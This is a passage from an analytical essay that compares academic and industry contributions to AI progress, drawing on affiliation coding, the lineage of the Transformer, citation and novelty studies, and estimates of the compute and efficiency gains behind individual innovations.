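The other three still count as industry work under the same rule. Nine of the PTD-P paper's 12 authors worked at the chip maker Nvidia and one at Microsoft. The first author, Deepak Narayanan, listed both Stanford and Microsoft, and another author listed only Stanford. The only university affiliation on the Transformer paper is Aidan Gomez's with the University of Toronto, but according to a footnote, he did the work while at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs.

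A recount of the catalogue gives different results depending on how it treats these four papers:

- If any university author makes a paper joint, the catalogue has 7 academic entries, at least 4 joint ones and at most 25 from companies alone. University researchers then had a part in at least 31% of the innovations.
- If each joint paper counts half for each sector, universities have 9 of the 36, or 25%.
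- If credit goes to authors in equal parts, and those with two affiliations split theirs evenly, universities have 7.9, or 22%.

Other papers in the industry column may also have university authors, which would raise all three figures. But academic entries may have company authors. The rule affects any precise percentage, but recoding these papers doesn't come close to reversing industry's lead.

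A paper's classification can also depend on which version is used. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) first appeared in December 2014. A later version lists Diederik Kingma at both the University of Amsterdam and OpenAI, and Jimmy Ba at the University of Toronto, although OpenAI didn't exist until 2015. Cottier and colleagues treat Adam as academic, but anyone who relied on the later version could easily credit OpenAI with half of it.

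The same problem affects automated databases. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, attributed AlexNet to OpenAI because a journal republished the 2012 paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked there. It also swapped two authors' employers, listing Hinton at OpenAI and Sutskever at Google. The original paper listed no company affiliations. Cottier and colleagues removed the 2017 version from their citation data by hand because its 18,199 citations would have distorted OpenAI's figures.

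### The ancestry of the Transformer

Even with perfect records of who wrote each paper, the answer to where a technique came from would depend on how far back one looked. The Transformer is a good example because it is important and its inventors documented its sources carefully.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) came from Google. Six of its eight authors list Google as their affiliation, Aidan Gomez lists the University of Toronto, and Illia Polosukhin lists none but did the work at Google. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention the paper uses.

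Attention came from universities. Earlier translation networks compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They let the network search the original sentence for the relevant parts each time it predicted a word of the translation. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and Cho and Bengio were at the Université de Montréal.

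Other researchers then tried self-attention, which relates the tokens of a single text to one another. The Transformer does this with the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold, respectively, a query, a key and a value for each token, all of which are lists of numbers. Multiplying a token's query by every token's key gives a score for each key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The token's output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. Vaswani and colleagues note that researchers already used the same formula without the division by √d, where d is the length of a key. They added the division because they suspected that very large scores would slow down learning.

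More radically, "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrent network altogether. Most earlier models that used attention also had a recurrent network, so they still had to process text in order. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes much better use of GPUs. The paper describes it as the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention.

The Transformer also needed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They let information pass through many layers without getting lost and make very deep networks easier to train. He, Zhang and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, introduced them in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and used them to train image-recognition networks with up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a well-known earlier design.

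Seven months before, researchers at IDSIA, an institute with ties to two Swiss universities, had published a related idea. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) let information bypass layers through gates that learn how much of it to pass on unchanged. This let them train networks with hundreds of layers. In a longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), they wrote that they were inspired by the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997. One line of research behind the Transformer therefore goes back to the LSTM, the kind of network the Transformer replaced.

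Layer normalization, which the Transformer applies after each residual connection, came from the University of Toronto, though Geoffrey Hinton, one of its developers, also worked at Google. It adapts batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using statistics from a whole batch of examples. Layer normalization calculates those statistics separately for each example, which makes it easier to apply to text. The Transformer's inventors also used Adam to train the model and byte-pair encoding to divide up the text, both of which came from universities.

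Who gets credit for the Transformer depends on how far back one traces its techniques, and there is no natural place to stop. If one stops at the 2017 paper, the credit is Google's. One step further back, Montreal, Bremen, Microsoft, Toronto and Google share it, and another step adds the Swiss lab. The universities' share generally grows as one goes back to decades when few companies did this kind of research.

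Adding attention, residual connections, layer normalization and Adam to Barnett's catalogue would raise the academic share of a simple tally only from 19% to 22.5%, or to 25% if layer normalization counts as academic. Including these techniques would matter much more if the tally weighted innovations by their effect, because any credit for the Transformer that moved from Google to earlier university work would then count for far more than one entry in 36.

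## Which sector's papers are cited, novel and early

Tracing techniques through technical reports covers only a few dozen techniques in a handful of models, while Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024 alone. Several studies have therefore compared universities and companies across thousands of papers, using citations, reference lists and keywords. These methods measure how much attention other researchers paid to a paper, which may have little to do with whether anyone built its ideas into a model.

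### Citations per paper and in total

Liang and colleagues studied papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They classed each team as academic, industry or mixed by searching the authors' affiliations for known companies and for words such as "university". They counted a paper as highly cited if its citations over the next five years put it in the top tenth for its year. Papers from 2015 by industry-only teams were about 74% more likely to be highly cited than those by academic teams, and papers by mixed teams were even more likely to be.

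Part of this gap reflects who the authors are. The less experienced authors on industry teams had typically been publishing for a little over five years, compared with a little over three at universities, where many were presumably students writing their first papers. Senior authors in the two sectors had similar records. Adjusting for team size, the authors' past records, year and field reduced the difference in citations between academic and industry teams by about 30%. It also reduced mixed teams' lead over industry teams by more than a third, perhaps because mixed teams tend to be larger.

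Simon Rodriguez, Tim Hwang and Rebecca Gelles, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked instead at the 100 most-cited machine-learning papers of each year. They found that papers written only by university authors have been a stable majority of these since 2010, and that companies' most-cited papers are mostly joint work with universities.

The two findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues give a rate per paper and CSET gives a total. Universities publish so many more papers that they can have a lower success rate and still write most of the successful ones. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, give an idea of the difference in volume. They counted papers posted to the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication:

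| Year | Academic | Industry | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 |

In 2021, academic papers outnumbered industry-only papers by about seven to one. If each industry paper was 74% more likely to be highly cited, universities would still have written about four times as many highly cited papers as companies working alone. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of papers.

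A majority of the highly cited papers is harder for universities to reach, because they have to produce more of them than industry-only and mixed teams combined. If every paper with a company author had the 74% advantage, academic teams would need to write about 64% of all papers to produce half of the highly cited ones. Their actual share on arXiv is close to that. Maganur and Kejriwal's software couldn't classify about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of the unknown ones by hand for each year and found that most were academic. If the rest divide in the same proportions, universities wrote about 64% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025, and industry-only teams about 9%. Because the samples are small, the 2025 figure could be off by around five percentage points. Universities probably had a larger majority of the highly cited papers in the 2010s, when companies took part in a smaller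 share of papers.

Maganur and Kejriwal also found fewer mixed teams than if authors had chosen their co-authors at random from both sectors. But people mostly write papers with their own colleagues, so a comparison of two neighbouring universities would probably also find fewer mixed teams than random choice would produce.

In Stanford HAI's annual lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers, academia wrote more papers than any other sector every year from 2021 to 2024. Industry wrote 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024, even as its share of notable models rose to about 90%. The 2024 list may change because its papers are still gathering citations. The industry figure also excludes papers written jointly with other sectors. Google contributed to seven papers on the 2024 list, more than the industry total, so it must have written at least one with a partner from another sector.

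Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast between papers and models. In their set of leading models from 2022, purely industry teams built 25 and purely academic teams built 2. The models came from an early version of Epoch AI's data, so this result is not independent evidence of industry's lead in building models.

Industry-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding that researchers acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, 12% of the papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with only public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with none. But university researchers often receive company grants, while a company's own staff may not acknowledge their employer as a funder. The difference in citations may therefore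 reflect which academics companies choose to support as much as it reflects research inside companies.

### Novelty and disruption

Academic teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues estimated from reference lists. Their measure, atypicality, is based on the idea that a paper citing an unusual combination of sources probably combines ideas in an unusual way.

To calculate it, a researcher takes every pair of references in a paper and notes where each was published. A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs. For each pair of conferences or journals, the researcher counts how often papers cite the two together and compares this with the number expected if references were shuffled at random:

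z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

A pair of computer-vision conferences has a high z because papers often cite them together. A vision conference paired with a radiology journal probably has a low or negative z. The median z across all of a paper's pairs measures how conventional the paper is, and the tenth-percentile z, which captures its most unusual pairs, measures how atypical it is. Liang and colleagues reverse the sign so that a higher score means more novelty.

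In 2020, the median atypicality score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Scores can be negative, and the ratio depends on how close the industry median is to zero, so it doesn't mean that academic teams' papers were 2.8 times as novel.

After adjustment for field, team size and seniority, academic teams still scored about 21 points higher than industry teams. Field made more difference than sector, with robotics papers scoring about 46 points higher than papers on language processing, the lowest-scoring of the five fields. Since language processing is the field behind ChatGPT, its low score is weak evidence that it was the least innovative part of AI.

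The low score makes more sense given that atypicality measures how unusual a paper's list of references is. One highly atypical paper that Liang and colleagues mention applies a type of neural network to chest X-rays, combining machine learning, statistics and radiology. A paper that applies an ordinary method to a new subject can therefore score higher than one that introduces a much better method by combining two ideas from the same conference. Atypicality can miss academic contributions as well as industry ones. RMSNorm and AdamW, for example, both came from universities, but neither requires an unusual list of references.

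Liang and colleagues also measured disruption, meaning how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. Their index looks at later papers and checks whether they cite the paper itself, its references or both. In its standard form, the calculation is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, D is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, when everyone ignores the sources.

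Industry papers scored 42% higher on average than academic ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that industry teams more often propose new network architectures that make older ones obsolete, or that researchers in other fields cite industry papers without knowing the earlier work.

However, people can stop citing an idea while still using it. Every Transformer uses attention, which came from Montreal and Bremen. When someone cites the Transformer paper but not the 2014 paper on attention, the Transformer paper's disruption score rises as if it had made attention obsolete. A short reference list also tends to raise a paper's score, because later researchers have fewer of its sources to cite.

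Earlier studies of science in general found that novel papers tend to attract more citations, though sometimes only after a delay. In AI, academic papers were more novel but less cited, and the citation gap did not shrink with time. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so quickly that a paper overlooked at first is soon out of date, or that academic papers may have an indirect influence by inspiring other papers that become widely cited.

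In teams that mix industry and academic researchers, the sector of the lead authors seems to matter more than the mix itself. Papers whose first and last authors both worked in industry were more cited and more disruptive, while those with academics in both positions were more novel and less cited. Joint projects therefore don't usually combine the strengths of the two sectors.

### Who takes up a topic first

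Companies may also move into new areas sooner. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 for the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement". The share of papers containing these words was 11.5 percentage points higher in industry than in academia, and academia was about two years behind. The words "convolution" and "deep" showed a similar pattern.

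The search covered each paper's full text, including references, so a paper could count just because it cited another paper with "adversarial" in the title. Hagendorff and Meding identified companies from a list of names that omits OpenAI and Baidu, so a joint paper by OpenAI and the University of California would count as academic. Mistakes like these probably affect too few papers to account for the whole gap.

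The two-year lag is in the share of papers containing these words. Universities may well have published more such papers than companies even while their share was lower, because purely academic papers were the largest group at all three conferences.

People who take up an idea early often did not originate it. The word "adversarial" covers two main ideas. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this method at the Université de Montréal in 2014. An adversarial attack is a tiny change to an image that makes a network misidentify it. A 2013 paper by researchers from Google, New York University and the Université de Montréal drew attention to these attacks. Reinforcement learning is decades older than either idea.

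All these ideas were public by 2015, when Hagendorff and Meding's data begin. Their figures can show that companies adopted the ideas faster, but not that companies invented them. A few labs may account for much of the difference. DeepMind, for example, which Google bought in 2014, specialised in reinforcement learning.

Early uptake can still contribute to progress, because the first people to work on a new method have the best chance of improving it. There is also some evidence that influence runs both ways. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* compared the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures that academic and industry researchers mentioned in papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The two groups' work became more alike, especially after major technical changes. Universities were the main source of knowledge for much of this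 period, but citations between the sectors became more balanced when the field was adopting a new approach.

The sectors are also less separate than these comparisons suggest. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15 to 20% of purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. They also found that industry papers received more citations in every year they studied, but caution that companies tend to hire already successful academics, so the advantage may come from the researchers rather than their employers.

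### Compute and citations

Two recent studies found only a weak connection between how much compute a paper used and how many citations it has. This is some evidence against the idea that access to compute is what makes research influential.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that can be adapted to many tasks. These papers made up 2% of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the papers in the study and industry researchers led 1,425, judged by the senior author's main affiliation. The total seems to include some papers that ICLR, one of the conferences, rejected. This method assigns each joint paper to a single sector, so a project that relied on a company's computers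 counts as academic if the senior author was a professor.

Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry in the hardware used for a typical paper. The papers' topics help explain this. Only 13% were mainly about pretraining, and most were about running or adapting existing models, which takes much less hardware.

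Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total hardware capacity, which also accounts for chip speed. Rejected ICLR papers had used slightly less hardware on average than accepted ones, but the ranges were very similar.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set it mentioned by the chips' top speed. The median total rose from 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, slightly more than the top speed of a single H100.

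Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware capacity accounted for 84 to 90% of the total capacity, but received 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. If hardware made no difference, they would have received about 20% of each. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited 10% for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference and team size. A tenfold increase in hardware capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. Hardware explained less than half a percent of the variation in citations beyond what the other factors explained. On a second measure, which ranked papers against a broader field, the rise was only 1.3 points, and the true figure could be zero.

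Hardware may matter more for the rare paper that becomes very famous. When Chen and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, which give great weight to a few hugely popular papers, ten times the capacity was associated with 61% more citations. This link could arise because well-known groups have both more GPUs and more readers. Adjusting for the authors' earlier citations and similar factors slightly reduced the rise in percentile points, from 3.1 to 2.7, in the papers with enough data for this test.

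These results allow a rough estimate of how much hardware contributes to industry's lead in citations. Papers with a company author reported about 85% more hardware capacity than other papers on the same topic from the same year and conference. At 3.5 percentile points for every tenfold increase in capacity, that difference would account for about one point. Even the fivefold gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2021 would account for only about 2.5 points. The lead in citations among ordinary papers probably has more to do with the researchers, their choice of topics and their employers' reputations.

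However, comparing papers within a topic, as Chen and colleagues do, could hide part of the effect. A group with plenty of GPUs can choose a popular subject that needs them, such as AI agents, and gain citations that way. The comparison leaves out this benefit.

### Missing data on hardware

Missing data is also a serious problem in both studies. Only about 17% of the papers Hao and colleagues collected gave the number of GPUs, so the median of four comes from a possibly unusual minority.

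Hao and colleagues checked the reliability of published GPU counts by surveying 229 lead researchers about 312 papers. The researchers could give a count for 288 of these. Human readers found the count in only 172 of the papers, and the language model used to collect the study's data found it in 116. Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the survey answer for 140 papers. The researchers had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these, and fewer in 15%. Some said their published count excluded experiments that didn't make it into the final paper.

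A group that tries 20 ideas and publishes the one that worked may report only the hardware it used for the last experiment. Discovering the method could have taken many times more compute.

Chen and colleagues had better coverage, with both the type and number of GPUs for 38.5% of their papers. Reporting improved from about 15% of papers in 2020 to 49% in 2025. They found that the type of organisation made almost no difference to whether a paper included these details, once they accounted for year, conference and topic. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect secretive companies, but the heaviest users of compute in both sectors may still have been the least forthcoming.

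As in the NeurIPS 2021 comparison, hardware capacity leaves out how long the chips ran. When Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers by hand, only 92 gave any information about running time or a similar measure of use. Researchers who query a commercial model remotely may report no hardware at all, although the company running it may use a great deal.

Finally, neither study covers many projects at the scale that matters most for the largest models. In Chen and colleagues' data, 95% of the papers that gave full details used the capacity of about six H100s or less. The results suggest that a university group with four GPUs is at little disadvantage in citations compared with a group with 40, but they provide very little evidence about what researchers can discover with thousands.

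### From citations to working systems

Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides using a new method. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most common choice in research on foundation models. A researcher who tests or adapts Llama will normally cite Meta's paper about it, even if the work is unrelated to any technique Meta invented. Companies that release popular models therefore collect citations from researchers who use those models, as do people who publish widely used datasets or tests.

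However, attention and residual connections are missing from Barnett's catalogue, which suggests that papers can stop citing the most successful methods altogether. Engineers who build commercial products may also never publish a paper in which they could credit the inventors of their tools.

Citation habits also differ between the sectors. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams were especially likely to cite other industry teams, while academics cited both sectors more evenly. Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar pattern among papers with industry funding, which also cited newer work. As industry publishes more, these habits raise the citation counts of company papers and lower those of older university research, regardless of which methods people use. Liang and colleagues add that some researchers may cite papers from large companies because they seem more reliable.

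Highly cited papers do sometimes introduce methods that developers adopt. Liang and colleagues' example of a highly cited paper is the one that introduced the optimizer Adam. But the top tenth of AI publications from 2024 alone would contain almost 26,000 papers, and Barnett found only 36 innovations across two families of models. Even if all 36 came from highly cited papers, nearly all highly cited papers would have contributed no listed innovation to these models. The 74% advantage of industry teams is an average over this larger group, and it could be quite different for the few papers whose methods developers adopted.

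## How much computing the innovations took

Most published papers report using only a few GPUs, but most published methods never reach a leading model. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that did, mainly to find out how much compute each one took. The estimates help show whether the companies behind 29 of them needed company-sized clusters.

### How Barnett made the estimates

For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total training compute of all the models described in the paper that introduced it. The totals include ablations, which are runs that remove or replace one component to see how much it matters. Some researchers supplied figures privately. Barnett also worked out hardware capacity from the number and type of chips, but the information was missing for 13 innovations.

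Nine innovations used so few operations that Barnett treats their total as negligible. Among the other 27, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). A dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so researchers must also have been spending more. At these rates, the compute used for a typical innovation rises about a hundredfold in five years, while the compute a fixed budget buys rises less than fourfold.

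Training runs grew even faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models rose by a factor of 4.1 a year. The experiments behind new methods therefore became smaller relative to the training runs that used those methods.

### What would fit on one machine

Barnett then considered how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half ran on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The table divides all 36 entries by sector, once by total operations and once by hardware. It puts GPT-2's training compute at roughly 2×10²¹ FLOP and the capacity of eight H100s at 8,000 TFLOP/s.

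| | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible FLOP | 1 | 8 |
| Up to 2×10²¹ FLOP | 5 | 7 |
| More than 2×10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 14 |
| Hardware up to 8,000 TFLOP/s | 5 | 9 |
| Hardware above 8,000 TFLOP/s | 1 | 8 |
| Hardware unknown | 1 | 12 |

Six of the seven academic innovations stayed within GPT-2's compute, compared with 15 of the 29 from industry. But a group with a single machine has to stay within both limits, and 22 of the 36 innovations, 20 of them from industry, exceeded at least one.

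The hardware figures are also skewed in favour of small groups, because 12 of the 15 innovations that took more than 2×10²¹ FLOP have no hardware figure. If all 12 used more than eight H100s' worth of chips, which seems likely, the share of innovations that needed no more than that falls from about 60% of the known cases to about 40% of the catalogue.

These limits are very low by industry standards. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s perform about 2.8×10²⁰ operations a day, so they would get through GPT-2's training compute in about a week. The same conversion gives the following times for some of the catalogue's experiments:

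| Innovation | Sector | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Industry | 4.0×10¹⁹ | under 4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Academic | 6.2×10²⁰ | about 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Industry | 1.9×10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Industry | 1.05×10²³ | 380 days |
| Annealing on high-quality data (2024) | Academic | 1.25×10²³ | 450 days |
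| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's tests (2024) | Industry | 1.7×10²³ | 630 days |
| Multi-token prediction, Meta's tests (2024) | Industry | 3.85×10²³ | nearly 4 years |

A utilisation of 40% is optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining, and at those rates the same computation would take 1.1 to 2.7 times as long.

A team would rent more chips rather than wait 630 days for DeepSeek's tests. At 40% utilisation, the tests take about 120,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $180,000 to $360,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. Meta's tests, the largest in the catalogue, would cost $400,000 to $800,000. Few university groups could spend that much on one idea, but it is far less than the billions that OpenAI spends on research compute. All the published experiments in the catalogue together took about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice the training compute of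 Llama 2 70B.

The finding that about half the innovations would fit on a small machine holds better for older innovations than for recent ones. Thirteen of the 15 innovations from before 2022 used no more compute than GPT-2, while all eight from 2024 used more. Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a non-negligible amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will equal about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would need a month.

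Differences in age also complicate the comparison between sectors. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the median academic innovation took about 4×10²⁰ FLOP and the median industry one about 10²², but the academic innovations are older on average. Among innovations from the same year, the gap varies. In 2017, the experiments for the Transformer took only about twice as much compute as those for AdamW, from the University of Freiburg. In 2022, the experiments for DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws took 170 times as much as those for FlashAttention. In 2024, the one academic innovation took more than Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3.

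### Few operations but many chips

The total number of operations used to develop an innovation can be a poor guide to whether a small group could have done the work. For example, a new way to divide training among thousands of chips can be tested without training a whole model. The method performs the same mathematics as before, so a few passes through the network are enough to show whether it is faster, but those passes still require thousands of chips.

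Narayanan and colleagues tested PTD-P, a combination of parallel methods, on 3,072 GPUs. It used negligible FLOP but had the largest hardware capacity in the catalogue, at 479,232 TFLOP/s. ZeRO, which avoids storing the same data on every chip, also used negligible FLOP but ran on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. At least five of the eight industry innovations with negligible FLOP exceeded the eight-H100 limit.

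Some of these figures may be too low. Barnett's figure for PTD-P works out at 156 TFLOP/s per GPU, but elsewhere Barnett treats the A100, the chip used in those tests, as twice as fast. Doubling the figure would not change PTD-P's place in the table, but an error of that size could change the place of a borderline case.

For this kind of work, a small group can't compensate by running its machine for longer. It could rent a large cluster briefly, if a provider had enough connected chips available and the group had engineers who could use them. At Denain and Wu's prices, 3,072 H100-class chips would cost $110,000 to $220,000 a day. A team with eight GPUs also has little reason to work on coordinating thousands of them.

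Academic experiments can still use a lot of hardware. Those on context parallelism, which Barnett codes as academic, ran on hardware with a capacity of 400,000 TFLOP/s, or about 400 H100s, although they took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

### What the estimates leave out

Barnett counts only the experiments in the final papers, leaving out failed attempts and preliminary work, which can take much more compute than the published results. Company spending gives some idea of how much. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute budget on the final training runs of released models, and Denain and Wu found that the share was also low at Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%).

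These ratios don't apply directly to a single innovation, but they make a tenfold undercount of compute plausible. If every non-negligible innovation took ten times as much compute as its paper reports, the number that took no more compute than GPT-2 would fall from 21 to 15.

The catalogue also has no entry for later validation of most innovations. A first paper may show that a method works on a small model, while the evidence that convinces developers comes from someone else's larger tests. Fill-in-the-middle training is an example in the catalogue, with 6.6×10²² FLOP for the original experiments and 8.6×10²² for DeepSeek's later check.

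On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it. The estimates are a lower bound on what the teams used, as Barnett points out, but they may have needed less. With less compute, they could have tried smaller models and stopped unpromising runs earlier. If they had managed with a tenth of the reported amount, 25 innovations would have taken no more compute than GPT-2. The plausible range is therefore 15 to 25 of the 36.

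A shortage of compute could also change which ideas people pursue. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that labs with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a lab with enormous training runs has more to lose if an untested method fails. One example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI but still far more than a university group. Barnett estimates that its experiments on this method took 1.56×10²³ FLOP, or more than 18 months on eight H100s.

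### How much each innovation saved

All these counts give a method that saves 5% of the compute the same weight as one that saves 95%. To compare innovations by their effect, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the improvement. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute, its gain is 2.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, measured such gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

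| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler and older optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training updates | under 1.05 |
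| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

The gains from separate changes don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together to recreate something close to the 2017 Transformer. They expected a 3.55-fold difference based on the separate results but found only a 1.33-fold one. They suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, so removing one modern part from a modern design does more damage than its original contribution would imply.

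Estimates for a single method also vary. Gundlach and colleagues found that rotary encoding improved efficiency by 44%, while one other group had estimated 70% and another 10 to 30%.

They then compared LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A / Cᵅ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is the training compute. The constant 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. A and α depend on the architecture, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The estimated α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the recreated 2017 Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers therefore raised α considerably, and all the later changes together barely raised it further.

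Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM depends on the amount of compute. With these exponents, the gain grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The latest version of the paper gives a gain of 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, 29 at about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP and, by extrapolation, 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

The other innovation whose gain clearly grew with scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching from the first approach to the second. It gives a gain of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3×10²² and about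 7 at 10²³.

Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3×10²² FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. On this scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the progress.

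The share of the gain that comes from the two changes is more reliable than the total. The 2026 conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, about twice the later figure, but the share was almost the same, at close to 90%. Raising or lowering the difference between the two architectures' slopes by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

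The weakest part of the analysis is the long extrapolation from small experiments, which Epoch AI also criticises. Gundlach and colleagues concede that researchers know much less about how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They also don't know how many developers followed the 2020 advice before Chinchilla, and if few did, the 3.7-fold gain is too high.

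Another uncertainty could strengthen their conclusion. They assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰. If the gain does grow with compute, even more of the progress came from innovations that work best at scale.

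### Counting innovations by their gain

Both dominant changes came from Google labs, the Transformer mainly from Google Brain and Chinchilla scaling from DeepMind. Industry's share is therefore even larger when innovations are weighted by their gain than in a plain count, where universities have 19% of the catalogue. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Google would get 88% of the credit. Universities would get about 3% even if they were credited with all the smaller changes, or 12% if they were also credited with mixture-of-experts.

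But the measure misses most of what universities contributed to the catalogue. FlashAttention, warp specialization and context parallelism save time and make larger models practical by running the same calculations faster or spreading them across more chips. They don't reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. Gundlach and colleagues left byte-pair encoding and better training data out of the total because they considered the available estimates too uncertain. AdamW was no better than Adam in their tests. Of the seven academic entries, only RMSNorm, with a gain of 1.09, clearly counts.

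The measure is just as unfair to much of industry's work. Ten of the industry entries also do equivalent mathematics more efficiently, including nearly all the methods for training across many chips. Without such methods, developers couldn't have trained models large enough to benefit from Chinchilla scaling.

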